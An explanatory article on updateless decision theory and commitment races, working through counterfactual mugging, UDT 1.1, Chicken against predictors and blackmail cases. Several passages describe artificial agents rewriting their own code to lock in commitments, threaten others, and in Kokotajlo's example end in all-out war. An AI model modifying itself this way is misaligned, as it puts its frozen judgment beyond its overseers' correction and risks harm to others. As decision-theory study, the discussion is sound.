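# Updateless decision-making and commitment races

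## What are updateless choice and a commitment race?

In updateless decision-making, an agent follows the plan that looked best under a fixed, earlier set of beliefs, even after learning things that would otherwise change its choice. In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others will do. The first idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and the second to game theory, the study of agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Much of the writing on both has appeared since 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. By then, academic philosophers had spent some decades on a related question, whether a rational agent should stick to a plan when the time comes to carry it out.

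Both ideas concern what an agent can gain by giving up its freedom to reconsider. The simplest case has only one decision in it.

### Counterfactual mugging

In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a stranger who predicts people's behaviour very well tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Both know the rules, and the game happens once. The coin lands heads, and the stranger asks for the $100.

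An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before the observations in question, which here means one half for heads and one half for tails. A *policy* is a full plan that covers what to do after each possible observation. Only heads calls for a decision in this game, so there are two policies, paying on heads and refusing on heads. The *ex ante* value of a policy is its value judged from the prior, before the agent has observed anything:

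Pay: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

Refuse: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Paying can still be the better policy if the stranger sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability *q*, whichever policy the agent has. Paying is then worth 500*q* − 50 dollars, and refusing is worth 500(1 − *q*) dollars, because he sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is worth more when *q* is above 0.55, which is not much better than guessing.

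An *updateful* agent always chooses what is best given everything it has learned so far. Suppose that before the toss, someone offers it a device that will force it to pay on heads. The agent can foresee that it will refuse to pay without the device, so its expected gain is $0 without the device and $450 with it. It should be willing to buy the device at any price below $450.

But suppose nobody sells such a device. The coin lands heads, and the agent recalculates. Tails now has probability zero, so paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, and the agent refuses. Its preferences are the same as before the toss, and it had already considered that the coin might land heads. The only change is that the tails branch, which contains the $1,000, has gone from half the weight in its calculation to none. This has much the same effect as if the agent had stopped caring about something it used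 to care about.

The two best-known decision theories both recommend refusing to pay. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what one should expect on learning that one had performed them. After heads, paying has no benefit under either theory to offset the lost $100. An agent that follows either theory is consistent, at least if it thinks ahead, because it never planned to pay. Before the toss, though, it would willingly have turned itself into an agent that decides differently.

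An *updateless* agent pays, and needs no commitment device to do so. It follows the policy that is best ex ante, even after observations that would change its choice if it updated on them. It still has to look at the coin to know which part of its policy applies, but seeing heads doesn't change the weights it uses to compare policies.

Many people find the payment absurd because the money is gone, the tails world is not real, and nobody will ever pay the agent back. A defender of paying can grant all of this and still argue that an agent disposed to pay does better on average across the two ways the coin could have landed. The two sides disagree about the standpoint from which to judge a choice, and the $450 is a reason to pay only for someone who already accepts the standpoint from before the coin landed.

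### The rule, and the theories that use it

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the updateless rule as a formula. The agent chooses the policy σ that maximises

U(σ) = Σₒ p(σ → o) · u(o)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, *u(o)* is its utility (how much the agent values it), and *p(σ → o)* is its prior probability, supposing the agent implements σ. In the mugging, the policy of paying loses $100 or gains $1,000, each with probability one half, so its expected value is again $450. An updateful agent that has seen heads computes a similar sum for only the actions still open to it, using its updated probabilities.

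The arrow in *p(σ → o)* can be read in more than one way, because there is more than one way to suppose that an agent has a certain policy. On an evidential reading, the term is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given the policy. On other theories, it is the result of a hypothetical intervention. Macé and colleagues leave the choice open and treat updatelessness as a mode of planning that is distinct from any full theory of decision. An agent has to settle both which probabilities to plan with and how to suppose that it acts one way or another, and updatelessness determines only the first.

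Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is mostly about how an agent should work out what would follow from a choice. An agent that follows it asks what would happen if the mathematical function behind its decision had a different output. Its critics include the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*. One disputed case has two transparent boxes. The first holds $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take that box alone, and is otherwise empty. The second always holds $1,000. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more than taking only the first. He holds this view even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for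 the agent, so they favour taking only the first box. Someone who rejects their way of working out what would follow from a choice can still plan updatelessly, using conditional probabilities instead.

### Why UDT 1.1 chooses whole policies

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has grown into a family of theories. Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and returns an output Y. The world is a program that calls S. If a predictor in that world runs S, or something logically equivalent to it, the predictor gets the same output as the agent's body, so choosing an output means choosing it everywhere that S or an equivalent runs.

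Counterfactual mugging is Dai's first example, with a reward of $10,000 in place of $1,000. When the coin lands heads, the world program calls S directly and takes $100 if the answer is to pay. When it lands tails, the program calls a predictor, which tries to work out what S would have returned on heads. The agent has preferences about both runs. At no point does it strike out the tails run because its input reads "heads", so it pays, as long as the predictor is accurate by a large enough margin. (With the larger reward, an accuracy just above 50.5 per cent will do.)

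A second example of Dai's shows that this is compatible with learning in the everyday sense. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the algorithm must state a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The best function from past draws to predictions divides the number of red balls left by the total number left, so the prediction starts at 1/2 and drops to 4/9 if the first ball is red. These predictions match those of someone who updates on every draw, but the algorithm arrives at them by choosing the outputs that score best across all the orders in which the balls might come out.

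Dai's first version had a fault, and the fault explains why later discussions speak of policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives both versions in exact form. In UDT 1.0, an agent with input X ranks each possible output Y by

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is one way all the programs the agent cares about might run, U(E) is the utility of their running that way, and M is the probability that they run that way if the algorithm returns Y on input X. Dai calls M the "mathematical intuition". It has to cover the agent's uncertainty about what programs will do, which more computation could in principle remove. Dai left open how it should work.

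The agent can choose badly because it ranks outputs for one input at a time. Suppose a powerful being copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, both receive $10, and if they choose alike, neither receives anything. If copy 1's choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options look equally good. Either way the options tie, so copy 1 may as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they receive nothing. Two people could have agreed in advance that whoever is numbered 1 takes A and whoever is numbered 2 takes B.

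Dai's repair of February 2010, UDT 1.1, makes that agreement part of the procedure. The agent puts its input aside and ranks whole mappings *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

It finds the best mapping, *f\**, and only then looks up what *f\** prescribes for the input it received. The copying game has four mappings. Two send both numbers to the same letter and earn nothing. The other two send them to different letters and earn $10 for each copy. These two tie, but the copies share their code, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same mapping. That mapping assigns them different letters, so copy 1 outputs A and copy 2 outputs B. McAllister notes that the main calculation doesn't depend on any input, so an agent that remembers its result never has to repeat it.

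Choosing a whole policy is a straightforward fix only when the agents have the same source code and the same preferences. It lets an agent coordinate with itself, but it does not give two unrelated agents with opposed aims a common policy to choose.

### Resolute choice and binding

Philosophers had developed some of these ideas earlier. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, published in 1990, concerns an agent that adopts a plan and carries it through, even when a fresh calculation would favour dropping it. The theory is usually read as applying to plans the agent actually made. Under updateless choice, an agent should pay even if it first hears of the mugging after the coin has landed, and so never had the chance to make a plan, because paying would have been the best policy according to its prior.

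In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) lists McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman as having proposed alternatives to standard decision theory. The paper is about binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. Meacham distinguishes binding as an extra option, like the device before the coin toss, from binding as a kind of willpower. Willpower without the extra option doesn't help an agent that follows standard theory, because the agent won't carry out a plan that violates the theory as long as it follows the theory.

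Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a theory leads agents into disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability and not in the theory. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and argues against it. In the transparent-box case, an evidential decision theorist who can bind herself beforehand will bind herself to take one box, and will probably get the million. If she cannot bind herself, she takes both boxes and probably leaves with $1,000. Some other way of deciding would therefore have served her better by evidential decision theory's own standard. Meacham, following a question that Brian Skyrms raised in 1982, describes this as a failure to be self-recommending.

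Someone who accepts the Binding Principle will not see counterfactual mugging as an objection to updateful choice, because the agent's only problem was that it lacked a device to bind itself. Those who reject the principle think a theory is flawed if its agents would pay to escape their own later decisions, and updateless choice is one way to fix that flaw.

### Chicken and the race to commit

So far the agent has faced a coin and a predictor with no ambitions of his own. Matters change when the other party also has something to win. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (keep straight on) or swerve. Each wants to dare while the other swerves, and the worst outcome is that both dare. Take one of the drivers, whom Macé and colleagues name Alice, and give her these payoffs:

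| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | 0 | −10 |
| **Alice swerves** | between −1 and 0 | −1 |

Alice should dare if the other driver swerves and swerve if the other driver dares. A natural plan is to watch the other driver and do the opposite, which never ends in a crash. But a driver who knows that Alice follows this plan will make her swerve by daring, and she will get −1 every time.

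Suppose instead that Alice pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window, where the other driver can see it. He can now only swerve or crash, so he swerves, and Alice gets 0. She has done better by having fewer options, much as the updateful agent in the mugging would have done better with the device. But the other driver has the same reason to throw away his steering wheel. If both do it before either notices what the other has done, they crash and Alice gets −10.

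Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) named the general pattern in *The Commitment Races problem*, defining commitment races as situations in which consequentialists "want to make commitments as soon as possible". He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and gives no weight to history, such as whether someone's earlier malice caused its present predicament. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation. Kokotajlo grants that in ordinary life this worry is usually enough to stop people giving in, since a child who surrenders his lunch money today invites more bullying tomorrow. He is concerned with cases where the stakes are too high, or reputational effects too weak, for that to hold.

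Being first in such a race depends on the order in which the agents learn about one another while making their own choices, and only loosely on clock time. An agent that works out in advance that its rival will bind itself is already in the position of the driver who sees the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window, so it can lose before the rival has acted.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that a capable agent would foresee the crash and choose a better commitment, rather than bind itself before thinking the matter through. He answers that the agent has two conflicting motives. It wants to learn and think more before doing anything drastic, but it also wants its commitment in place by the time others learn about it, because only then can the commitment influence what they do. The agent will weigh the two motives, but the second still makes it commit earlier than it otherwise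 would, and so with less knowledge than it could have had. He compares this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot. Both would gain if both kept passing, yet each gains by stopping just before the other does.

The argument shows that the pressure makes commitments earlier, but not how much earlier. That depends on how much an agent expects to gain from moving first and how well it understands how harmful a clash would be, and Kokotajlo says he is not certain that the problem is a big one. But he describes a case in which the agents have good intentions and some foresight. Two artificial agents think briefly about commitment races, and each rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other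 uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Both solutions are formulas for dividing a gain fairly, but they don't always give the same division. Many years later the two agents meet, each makes what it considers a reasonable request, and their earlier commitments lock them into all-out war.

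## How can updateless choice replace hasty commitments?

An updateful agent that wants to bind itself must do so before it sees the other side's commitment, because afterwards it can only adapt to it. This pushes agents to make the early commitments that lead to war in Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*.

An updateless agent has no such deadline. It can watch what the other side does, think for as long as it likes, and then work out which policy was best ex ante. If that policy was to dare, it dares regardless of what it has seen. Yudkowsky claims in a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that information cannot harm an agent that thinks this way, unless someone punishes it just for learning.

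### Acting as if already bound

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and pay it to the driver. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the traveller is lying. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1 million.

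An updateful traveller who has reached the city has nothing more to gain by paying, so she won't pay. She can foresee this in the desert, which means she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest travellers equally often, the two policies have these ex ante values:

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

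Refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

A binding contract would save the updateful traveller, but she would need to have one ready when the driver arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on such devices because they take foresight and planning and can be expensive. An agent that follows functional decision theory acts as it would ideally have bound itself to act, and it can work out what to do when the situation arises.

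This involves two separate changes to how an updateful agent chooses, although *Functional Decision Theory* presents them as a single rule. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent that wants to act as it would have precommitted must choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and must stop conditioning on what it has observed. The traveller needs both changes. If she compares rules but takes her arrival in the city for granted, the rule of refusing still leaves her $1,000 better off. If she ignores her arrival but considers only what the act of paying would cause, refusing is still better, because paying cannot affect the driver's earlier judgement.

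Applied to commitment races, the idea is that an agent never has to commit to anything for strategic reasons, because it can do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to and ignore any information that would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, criticises this view, and his main objection concerns meetings between two updateless players. But he grants that, under some large assumptions, it could prevent commitments that were foolish even ex ante. In his example, which is close to Kokotajlo's war, two parties clash only because one had not considered some other impartial way of dividing the gains. That party would have had time to consider it if it had put off the choice.

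### Chicken against a predictor who moves first

Macé and colleagues analyze a version of Chicken in which Alice's opponent is a predictor. Her payoffs are the same as before, with −10 for a crash and −1 for yielding to a driver who dares. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. He is a *responsive* predictor, meaning that he foresees perfectly what she would do after each of his possible moves and plays the best reply to her policy.

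Alice's policy has to cover two observations, his swerving and his daring, so she has four policies to choose from:

| Alice's policy | The predictor's best reply | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | Swerve | 0 |
| Dare only if he swerves | Dare | −1 |
| Always swerve | Dare | −1 |
| Dare only if he dares | Swerve | between −1 and 0 |

Doing the opposite of what he does fails against him, as it does against any driver who knows her plan. If she always dares, he knows that daring would cause a crash, so he swerves and she gets 0. He moves first in time, but his move depends on her policy, which gives her the advantage a first mover would normally have.

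An updateful Alice cannot use this advantage. Once she has seen her opponent dare, she compares −1 with −10 and swerves, so she can only follow the second policy in the table. To get 0, she would have to throw out her steering wheel before he makes his prediction. An updateless Alice gets 0 without throwing out the wheel or deciding anything before he moves, as long as he can predict what she would decide. She never has to crash against this opponent, because he dares only against drivers who will swerve.

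### When the predictor may be stubborn

Always daring is best here only because Alice is certain what kind of opponent she has. Suppose instead that, with prior probability *p*, he is a *stubborn* predictor, who dares whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues admit that such a driver may be quite unlikely in a literal game of Chicken. They find it more plausible that a bargainer would behave similarly, for instance one who has already committed to a demand because of a view about fairness. They also count as stubborn a predictor who dares because he wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve.

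Alice does not know which kind of predictor she faces, so she weighs the two by her prior:

Always dare: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

Dare only if he swerves: (1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × (−1) = −1

The yielding policy is worth −1 whatever *p* is, because both kinds of predictor dare against it. Always daring is worth −10*p*, so Alice should choose it only if *p* is below 1/10. The other two policies in the table never do better than the better of these two. Always swerving is also worth −1. Against a stubborn predictor, daring only if he dares does as badly as always daring, and against a responsive one it does worse.

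If Alice thinks 2 per cent of her possible opponents are stubborn, always daring is worth −0.2, so she dares. If she thinks 30 per cent are, it is worth −3, so she gives way to a driver who dares, as an updateful Alice would. If she loses *c* in a crash and *y* by yielding, daring is the better policy when the proportion of stubborn opponents, *p*, is below *y*/*c*. If the crash were worth −1,000 instead of −10, Alice would dare only if she thought fewer than one opponent in a thousand was stubborn.

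An updateless agent such as Alice therefore dares only when daring gives her a better outcome on average, and otherwise yields. A driver who has hastily vowed never to give way will dare at every value of *p*, including values at which the vow does her great harm.

### What the cure requires

The other side has to be able to predict the policy, and a way of making decisions is much harder to see than a steering wheel flying out of a window. Macé and colleagues therefore say that the strategic advantage belongs to agents whom others know to be updateless. If the predictor doesn't believe that Alice is updateless, he will expect her to swerve like anyone else, and he will dare. In her calculation, he then counts as a stubborn predictor, and enough such disbelievers will push *p* above 1/10.

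DiGiovanni considers this credibility one of the large assumptions behind the solution. Updateful choice works well in the vast majority of situations, so he expects agents to be strongly inclined towards it. An agent that remains updateless must still work out, after the fact, what would have been best ex ante, and others may doubt that it will act on the answer. If Alice cannot convince them, she again has a reason to act early, in a visible and irreversible way.

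The prior also has to describe the opponents well. Suppose Alice puts *p* at 5 per cent when 40 per cent of the drivers she might meet are stubborn. She expects −0.5 from always daring but gets −4 on average, and yielding would have given her −1. With these payoffs, she can lose up to 9 per game on average by underestimating *p*. If she overestimates it and yields, she loses at most 1, which happens when every driver is responsive and daring would have given her 0. Because she is updateless, she cannot correct the mistake when she sees the predictor dare. If her prior leaves out stubborn drivers altogether, she will dare without having weighed the risk.

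When Alice does the thinking she has put off, she must also avoid updating on its results. To find the best policy, she has to reason about the predictor, and she may conclude that he will dare. If she treats that conclusion as settled and looks for the best reply, she will swerve and lose her advantage, just as if she had updated on seeing him dare. To keep her advantage, she must keep treating his move as dependent on her policy, even when she can calculate what he will do.

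The same difficulty arises in a 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The post recommends explicit commitments, but it too relies on agents being able to take their time. It argues that an agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and that because reading it would require simulating the other side, the agent can simply postpone the simulation. The author later conceded that this assumes both parties can think clearly about what to commit to without imagining each other accurately enough for threats to work, but still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working.

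Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent resists all threats, except those from opponents who bound themselves before they could know that it makes this exception. If agents make this exception, others gain by binding themselves blindly, and the race may start again. Yet the exception seems harmless to the agent making it, because it avoids clashes with such opponents and cannot have encouraged them, since they didn't know about it. Similarly, an updateless Alice who could tell the two kinds of predictor apart would yield to the stubborn ones, since that gives her −1 instead of −10 and doesn't change what they do.

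### Is it rational to carry out the policy?

Suppose *p* is 1/20, so Alice's best policy is always to dare, and suppose the predictor dares. A responsive predictor would have swerved, so she now knows that she is facing a stubborn one. If she dares, she will get −10 instead of the −1 she would get by swerving, and her choice will not change what he does.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes this kind of objection with a case of blackmail. Someone can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer, who predicts almost perfectly who will pay. The victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, because the blackmail is already happening and the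 victim can no longer avoid it. He accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued for the opposite verdict in such cases. They say that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one were bound. They also expect a correct theory of choice to recommend its own use, whereas causal decision theory recommends that agents stop using it in future dilemmas if they can. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory would endorse. Their main argument is that agents who choose their way end up with more of what they want.

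Schwarz points out that whether refusers do better than payers depends on whom one counts. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Refusers come out ahead only if the count includes everyone whom the blackmailer left alone. In Alice's case, once the predictor has dared, daring too is worth −10 and yielding is worth −1. If one starts counting before he moves, always daring is worth −0.5 and yielding is still worth −1. Schwarz agrees that the wider count makes sense for an engineer deciding what rule to build into an agent. But he thinks it is somewhat better to test a theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

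One defender, who writes on LessWrong as dxu, replied that the victim cannot assume the blackmail is really happening. The blackmailer has to work out what the victim would do, so the person considering the demand might be a hypothetical victim whose choice determines whether the real one receives it. Similarly, Alice might be reasoning inside the predictor's forecast, where a decision to drive on makes the real predictor swerve. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. dxu's reply is most persuasive if the predictor runs a simulation so detailed that Alice could not tell it from the real road. It is much less persuasive if he relies on her reputation or on general knowledge of how people like her behave.

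Schwarz also proposes getting the benefits of refusing by changing what the agent wants. A proud victim who would rather face ruin than submit has an ordinary reason to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will target someone else. Alice's pride would have to make giving way more than 9 points worse for her, so that yielding to a daring driver became worse than a crash. Pride that strong would make her crash into stubborn drivers at every value of *p*, so whoever gives it to her has to judge in advance how common such drivers are, which again amounts to an early commitment.

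Both sides could be right if they are answering different questions. Decision theory would then be about which act is rational now, and Schwarz could be right that Alice should swerve. Updateless and functional theories would be about what an agent should commit its future self to do. On this view, Alice makes one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and works out later what that covers. If she then drives on into a stubborn predictor, she can admit that the act is irrational but say that she is keeping a commitment that was worth making.

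A general commitment to updateless choice would replace many specific, hasty ones. Alice would still have to make it before her opponents predicted her behaviour, and be able to keep it. If she is likely to come to agree with Schwarz when she sees the predictor dare, a responsive predictor will foresee that and dare.

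## How can going updateless start a race?

An agent that goes updateless commits to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and it benefits more the sooner it makes this commitment. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares going updateless to "making a bunch of commitments all at once". He thinks agents who choose entirely by consequences have strong incentives to rewrite themselves this way as soon as they can.

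An agent that becomes updateless settles what it will do in every situation that its prior covers, including many it has never thought about, whereas a driver who throws away her steering wheel settles what she will do in only one game. Suppose Alice becomes updateless while she believes that 5 per cent of her opponents are stubborn. From then on she is committed to daring in every game of Chicken with her payoffs, to paying in any counterfactual mugging whose coin has not yet landed, and to paying the driver who rescues her from the desert. Her beliefs and preferences when she became updateless determine what she will do in each case, even if she has never heard of it, and she works out the answer when the case comes up.

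A mistake therefore does more harm than it would in a single commitment. An updateless agent with a wrong idea of how opponents behave in general will apply it to all of them, while a driver who misjudges one opponent and throws away her steering wheel loses only one game.

### From foresight to self-modification

Few agents would start out updateless. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* asks what could move other agents to begin acting like updateless ones. One answer is that an ordinary updateful agent can have its own reasons to commit to doing so. It foresees problems, such as counterfactual mugging, in which it will act differently from how it now wants itself to act. It can't list them all in advance, so it commits to handling each one as it would have wanted to if it had known about the problem when it made the commitment.

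Writers on LessWrong call the resulting agent "Son of X", where X is the decision theory the agent followed until then. An agent that followed causal decision theory (CDT) turns itself into Son of CDT, and one that followed evidential decision theory (EDT) turns itself into Son of EDT.

Alice is updateful, and she expects to meet many drivers who can predict her. She thinks 95 per cent of them are responsive and 5 per cent are stubborn. If she stays updateful, all of them will dare, and she will get −1 every time. If she rewrites herself so that she never revises those two percentages when choosing a policy, her policy will be to always dare. The responsive drivers will then swerve, and she expects −0.5 per game. So Alice, reasoning updatefully, decides to stop being updateful. She will still see and remember what happens to her afterwards, but she will always choose policies using the 5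 per cent and everything else she believed when she rewrote herself, whether she had good evidence for it or had never questioned it.

Waiting to rewrite herself would hurt Alice in two ways. A driver who makes his prediction before the rewrite may still expect her to yield. And anything she learns about other people's commitments before the rewrite becomes part of the beliefs she freezes. Suppose a driver binds himself to dare on Monday, Alice hears of it on Tuesday, and she rewrites herself on Wednesday. Her frozen beliefs then include the certainty that he will dare, so her best policy is to swerve for him. Kokotajlo says in the discussion under his post that an updateless agent will bully anyone it expects to give in, but will itself give in to any demand that it believed others had already committed to when it went updateless.

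Until she has rewritten herself, then, news about other drivers can hurt Alice, and she has a reason to act before she hears any.

Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is worst in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate and each has to infer what the other would do. In his view, many others are in effect observing an agent's thoughts and basing their decisions on them. The agent cannot bluff, and it always has a reason to commit before thinking any longer. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so each has to decide how much game theory to think through before committing.

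Kokotajlo also points out that people are bad at binding themselves for life, whereas an artificial agent might only need to change its own code to do so. If such agents do better the earlier they commit, their builders have a similar reason to hurry.

### Which moment's beliefs should the agent freeze?

The rewrite protects an agent only from information that arrives afterwards. Suppose an updateful agent first hears of counterfactual mugging when the stranger is already asking for the money. According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, becoming Son of X at that point gives it no reason to pay, because it freezes its beliefs when it already believes the coin landed heads. An agent that had been updateless all along, with a prior from before the toss, would pay.

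The post adds a case in which the choice of X matters. The stranger approaches after the agent has gone updateless, but says he made his prediction before then. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because the rewrite cannot have caused an earlier prediction. Son of EDT can still find a reason to pay, because becoming the kind of agent that pays is evidence about what the stranger predicted. Two agents could therefore rewrite themselves on the same day with the same beliefs and still treat opponents who made their predictions before the rewrite differently.

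An agent that rewrites itself today can also lose to one that froze its beliefs earlier. Suppose Carol went updateless in January and has dared ever since. Alice learns this in March and goes updateless in June. The beliefs she freezes in June include the fact that Carol dares, so she gives way and gets −1, while Carol gets 0. Alice's rewrite helps her against drivers she knows nothing about yet, but comes too late to help against Carol.

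Even if Alice remembers what she believed in January, before she had heard of Carol, she has no reason to freeze those beliefs instead. An updateful agent uses everything it knows to choose its rewrite, and Alice knows in June that freezing her January beliefs would mean driving straight at someone who will not swerve, and getting −10.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* discusses other motives that could make an agent disregard something it already knows. The agent might care about what happens in worlds that its observations have ruled out, perhaps because it thinks those worlds really exist. It would then pay in the mugging even if it had never had a chance to commit. Or it might suspect that it is inside the predictor's simulation, as dxu suggested about the blackmail victim. The post raises several problems with this second motive. A detailed simulation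 of a powerful agent takes a lot of computation, and a simpler one may decide differently from the original. The predictor could also simulate a version of the agent that wants staplers where the real one wants paperclips, in which case neither would care about benefiting the other.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post, asks how far back an updateless agent should go. It draws on a week of conversations with people who work on these theories, who disagreed about the answer. The most extreme view is that the agent should go back as far as possible, even to before it existed, since others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. But before it existed, the agent knew nothing about the universe, except perhaps what pure reason can establish.

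The author objects that priors are just mistaken beliefs unless they capture something about reality. An agent that updates on evidence can usually recover from a poor prior, because reasonable priors tend to converge as evidence comes in. An agent that keeps acting on its first prior may follow a bad strategy forever because of an early mistake, so the author "would not build a robot that way".

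A milder option is to freeze the agent's beliefs when it comes into existence, or shortly afterwards, when it knows at least the basic facts about the universe. The agent cannot make all its commitments at that point, because it has no time to think through every possible one. If it keeps the early beliefs and works out their consequences later, it can still act on the commitments it had no time to consider.

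The post suggests Son of EDT as a more conventional alternative, because it forms its commitments using everything it knows at the time. The author expects it to do about as well as UDT in practice, except perhaps around the moment of its creation. That exception matters because an agent that is free to rewrite itself might begin at once, while it still knows almost nothing. The author compares this to handing a newborn a screwdriver to modify itself, which is unsafe unless somebody can undo the changes and restart it. The danger may be smaller if the agent has to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to rewrite itself, because it will at least know that mathematics when it starts.

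Kokotajlo gives the human example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been physically able to make any commitment she liked. When he first learned about updatelessness, he himself resolved to be updateless from then on, and he writes that he is now glad he "couldn't actually commit to anything then". When a reader asked what would have happened if he had been able to, he had no clear example of something bad, only a nervous feeling. That is weak evidence of danger, though the resolution would have frozen his beliefs when he had only just learned of the idea.

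### Two agents that both want to decide first

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Abram Demski, who regards UDT as close to an ideal in many respects, describes what happens when two updateless agents meet. He pictures UDT as always trying to win a "most meta" competition. A UDT agent prefers to decide how it will respond to each possible piece of news before it sees any. It would rather understand how other agents' policies come about, and shape them to its own benefit, than take them as given and respond to them.

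An updateless agent in effect decides first against an updateful opponent, but two updateless agents cannot both decide first. Each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own, and must do this without letting what it learns change the standpoint from which it chooses. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

He compares their situation to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Other agents also sometimes have to choose at the same time as an opponent, but they can use their experience of earlier games to guess what the opponent will do. An updateless agent with a very early prior has given up that help.

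Trying to decide first also makes the decision harder. In Chicken, a driver who picks an act has two options. If she sees the other driver's move before making her own, she has four policies to choose from, as Alice did against the predictor. If she goes up another level and looks for a rule that assigns one of her four policies to each of the four he might have, she has 4⁴, or 256, rules to choose from. She wants her rule in place early, so that he has to take account of it, but this leaves her less time to compare the 256. The rule must also be simple enough for him to predict. Demski concludes that two people trying to decide on policies early are just like two people trying to decide on acts late, except that they have more options and less time.

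UDT 1.1 solved the copying game because both copies had the same code and therefore the same prior. Strangers may have different priors. Demski observes that people's beliefs agree as much as they do largely because everyone has spent a long time learning about the same world, so agents who set aside what they have learned also lose much of what they had in common.

### A crash between two careful agents

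Suppose Alice meets another driver, Ben, who has the same payoffs as she does. Both start out updateful. Each thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the other is responsive and a 5 per cent chance that the other is stubborn. As before, these odds make always daring worth −0.5 and yielding to a driver who dares worth −1.

On Monday, each agent rewrites itself to be updateless before learning anything about the other's policy. On Friday they meet on the road, both dare, and both get −10.

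Learning more during the week would not have helped them. Even if Alice had read Ben's code on Thursday and understood exactly what was going to happen, she would still have dared, because always daring was her best policy under the beliefs she froze on Monday.

Alice and Ben both did the arithmetic correctly, and five per cent may even be a good estimate of how many drivers dare out of obstinacy or a fixed idea of what is fair. Their mistake was to be almost sure, at 95 per cent, that the other would foresee their policy and play the best reply. In fact, each settles on a policy without doing so, and is therefore a stubborn opponent who dares whatever the other's policy is. Early on Monday, Ben would still have swerved for a driver he knew was going to dare. Alice wrongly assumed that this would remain true until he had seen her choice, because she did not allow for the possibility that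 he was making the same plan about her.

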